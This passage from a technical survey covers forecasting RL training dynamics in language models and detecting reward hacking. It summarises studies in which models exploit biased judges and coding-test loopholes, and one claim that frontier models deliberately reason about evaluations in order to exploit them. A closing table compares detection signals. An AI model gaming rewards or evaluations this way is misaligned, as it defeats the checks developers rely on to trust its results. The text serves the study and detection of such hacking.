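A forecast can also start from how the model has changed so far. In *Linear Dynamics in the RLVR Training of Large Language Models*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied training on verifiable rewards in 13 settings, with models of 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. They fitted a straight line to each weight's value over the course of training. They also had the original model write a set of solutions and fitted a line to the log-probability of every token in them. The median R², the share of the variation that the line accounts for, was above 0.7 for both weights and tokens in every setting. Ordinary supervised training gave 0.43 for weights and 0.34 for tokens.

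An R² above 0.7 does not rule out a sudden change. A linear fit to a quantity that stays at 0 for the first half of training and at 1 for the second half has an R² of 0.75. A linear fit to t² between t = 0 and t = 1 has an R² of 0.94, but it predicts 2.8 at t = 3, where the true value is 9. Forecasting later checkpoints is therefore a better test.

Wang and colleagues extended the line through two checkpoints and evaluated the model at the predicted weights. When they extrapolated from checkpoints at steps 0 and 300, accuracy on a mathematics competition kept improving until about step 900 and then declined. They attribute the decline to errors in the estimated direction, which grow as the extrapolation extends further.

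The most efficient schedule alternated 20 real training steps with 100 extrapolated ones. It exceeded 38% accuracy after 180 real steps, while ordinary training took about 1,100. This was possible because frequent remeasurement meant each forecast had to cover only 100 steps.

Wang and colleagues also extrapolated the model's outputs, and the result averaged 0.467 on four benchmarks, against 0.448 for the model that completed the training. They suggest that extrapolation avoided the instability that sets in late in training. Extrapolation is therefore useful for improving a model, but it was wrong as a forecast of the run because it did not predict that instability. In their experiments, the weights stopped changing linearly near the point where the model's outputs lost most of their variety. If the loss of linearity comes first, which they leave open, it could serve as an early warning.

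Their explanation for the straight lines also limits what an analyst can infer from those lines. A reward for the final answer gives each token a very noisy signal. Over many steps the noise cancels, leaving a steady drift towards patterns common in successful answers. They prove that, near the starting parameters and with a fixed mix of prompts, the gradient stays close to a fixed direction, that of the average gradient over the responses that succeeded at the start. An exploit that makes up one in 100,000 of those responses contributes one part in 100,000 to that average.

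Noise also makes a single gradient measurement a poor guide to this drift. In the same runs, individual gradients had a correlation below 0.03 with the main direction of change. Even at 0.03, if the noise in different batches were independent, an analyst would have to average about 370 gradients to raise the correlation to 0.5.

Cai and colleagues found that the largest component of the weight change, rescaled to the length of the full change, recovered about 99% of the trained models' reasoning performance on average. This component also moved almost linearly, so they could predict its later state from early checkpoints with an average error below 5%. Their acceleration method shortened training by a factor of up to 2.5 and kept more than 96% of performance. Part of their evidence for linearity is a regression of accuracy on this component. The forecasts are stronger evidence, because the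 regression has far more inputs than checkpoints and can produce a high R² even from noise.

A related method could predict a model's response by extrapolating from one reward to another. *Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026) describes training several copies of a coding model with increasingly strict tests, which use longer inputs and so require faster programs. Its hypothesis is that a line through two of the trained models may continue the trade-off between correctness and speed beyond the tests used in training. An analyst would still have to train and evaluate a model under a new test to check the prediction.

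### Tracking a known exploit

Wang and colleagues took their probe texts from the original model, so the probes would rarely include a behaviour that this model almost never shows. An analyst can add handwritten exploits to the set and compute their log-probabilities at every checkpoint. This can reveal that an exploit is becoming more likely long before it appears in a sample.

Extrapolating those log-probabilities linearly can still mispredict when an exploit will take over. The earlier one-in-a-million exploit reaches 50% after 111,000 steps, but if its log-probability kept rising at the average rate seen while its probability first doubled, it would take about 1.05 million. With exact gradients, 1/p changes almost linearly at first, falling by about 9 per step, and a line through 1/p predicts the takeover to within a few dozen steps. Under the natural policy gradient, the log-odds would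 rise linearly instead. The right quantity to extrapolate therefore depends on how the training method changes the probability.

Average scores at each checkpoint can also hide a decline. Ackermann and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on MATH, a set of mathematics problems, and grouped the test problems by how well the original model did on similar ones. Without a penalty, accuracy between steps 250 and 1,000 rose slightly on the easiest group, from 87.0% to 87.9%, but fell slightly on the hardest group, from 15.2% to 14.3%. Accuracy on the hardest group had earlier improved from 11.7%.

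### When hacking starts

Hacking can spread within a few dozen steps, as the rare exploit does, or over a large part of a run. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* describes experiments that planted a known bias in a judge to make the start of hacking visible. A 4-billion-parameter model earned a bonus of 0.5 whenever its answer had an irrelevant feature, such as self-praise. In the six runs where hacking appeared, it began between steps 68 and 478. In five of them, use of the shortcut then increased by at least 40% within 100 steps. The exception was a run that rewarded a strict format, which the model could produce only 66% of the time even when asked.

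The researchers say this hacking emerges gradually rather than abruptly, but the distinction depends partly on how often developers measure the model. If they save a checkpoint every 100 steps, one checkpoint may look normal and the next may show widespread hacking.

The researchers computed an odds ratio from the first 60 steps, before any hacking, by dividing the odds of using the shortcut in successful answers by the odds in unsuccessful ones. Runs with higher ratios tended to start hacking sooner. The rank correlation between the ratio and the starting step was −0.83, but there were only six runs.

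The covariance formula explains the pattern and identifies what the odds ratio leaves out. Let b be 1 if a response uses the shortcut and 0 otherwise, and let q be the shortcut's current frequency. If the judge's score is a clean score J plus a bonus α for the shortcut, a small increase in pressure changes q at the rate

Cov(b, J) + αq(1 − q).

The odds ratio reflects the first term, while the second depends only on the shortcut's frequency and the size of the bonus. With α = 0.5, the second term is 0.045 for a shortcut in 10% of responses and 0.00005 for one in 0.01%. Two further runs in the same study showed no hacking, and the researchers suspect that the model produced those shortcuts too rarely for training to discover the bonus.

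How often a model hacks before training does not determine when hacking becomes common during training. Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026), in *SimHack*, collected 325 training runs on programming problems with two known loopholes. They recorded the first step at which at least half of the responses exploited a loophole. Models that hacked more often before training did not always reach this point sooner. The timing also changed with the order of the problems, the number of responses per problem and the learning rate, and it varied between runs with identical settings.

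By chance alone, an exploit can first appear at very different steps in identical runs. Suppose each response has a one in 100,000 chance of containing the exploit and each step samples 1,000 responses. The exploit takes 100 steps to appear on average, but it has a 5% chance of appearing within about 5 steps and a 5% chance of taking more than 300. Even an analyst who knew the exploit's probability exactly could only predict a range of steps for its first appearance.

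Deng and colleagues therefore predict a distribution. Their simulator gives each programming problem a probability of a correct answer, a hack or some other outcome. At every simulated step it samples outcomes, then uses a rule to update the probabilities, and one problem's outcomes can affect the others. The researchers fitted the rule to ten earlier runs of a 0.6-billion-parameter model and used it to predict the results of eight new training setups for a 4-billion-parameter model.

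The simulator's estimate of the median starting step was off by 11.3% on average. Estimating it from five real runs of the same setup gave an error of 23.5%, because the median of so few runs is noisy. For the 20th percentile, which matters more to a developer who wants to stop before hacking dominates, the simulator was barely better than the five runs. The simulator also used the same pool of problems as the earlier runs and relied on a detector that already recognised the hacks, so these results don't show that it can predict hacking through a new loophole.

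Deng and colleagues cite a 2025 study by MacDiarmid and colleagues as one example of reinforcement learning finding initially rare hacks and quickly amplifying them. *Reward hacking is becoming more sophisticated and deliberate in frontier LLMs* argues that recent models often reason about how an evaluation works and then exploit it on purpose, whereas earlier systems usually found exploits by accident. If a model can work out an exploit as soon as it meets a flawed test, earlier checkpoints may contain no trend to extrapolate.

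### Comparing the signals

| Signal | What it can detect | False alarms | Blind spots | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hessian-vector products | Saddles | Sampling noise | Distant peaks and exploits missing from the sample | About one extra gradient per product |
| Random perturbations | Steep drops nearby | Sharp peaks where the proxy is correct | Narrow routes to better policies; flat but wrong peaks | One reward evaluation per perturbation |
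| Reward along a line | Cliffs and higher reward on that line | Dips that a curved path would avoid | Everything off the line | One reward evaluation per point |
| Gradient norm | Rapid change in progress | Early learning and reference resets | Flat but wrong peaks; hacking that has already taken over | Almost none, since training computes the gradient |
| Line through checkpoints | Continuation of common, steady changes | Bends caused by a new mix of prompts | Rare exploits and late instability | Two checkpoints, plus evaluation of the forecast |
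| Log-probability of written exploits | Growth of a known exploit before it appears in samples | Text that becomes likelier for harmless reasons | Exploits nobody has written down | One forward pass per text and checkpoint |
| Early odds ratio | Shortcuts that accompany success | Harmless habits of good answers | Shortcuts too rare to measure | Labels for early responses |
| Fitted simulator | When a known hack is likely to take over | Dates that some runs never reach | New loopholes and different tasks | Several smaller training runs |
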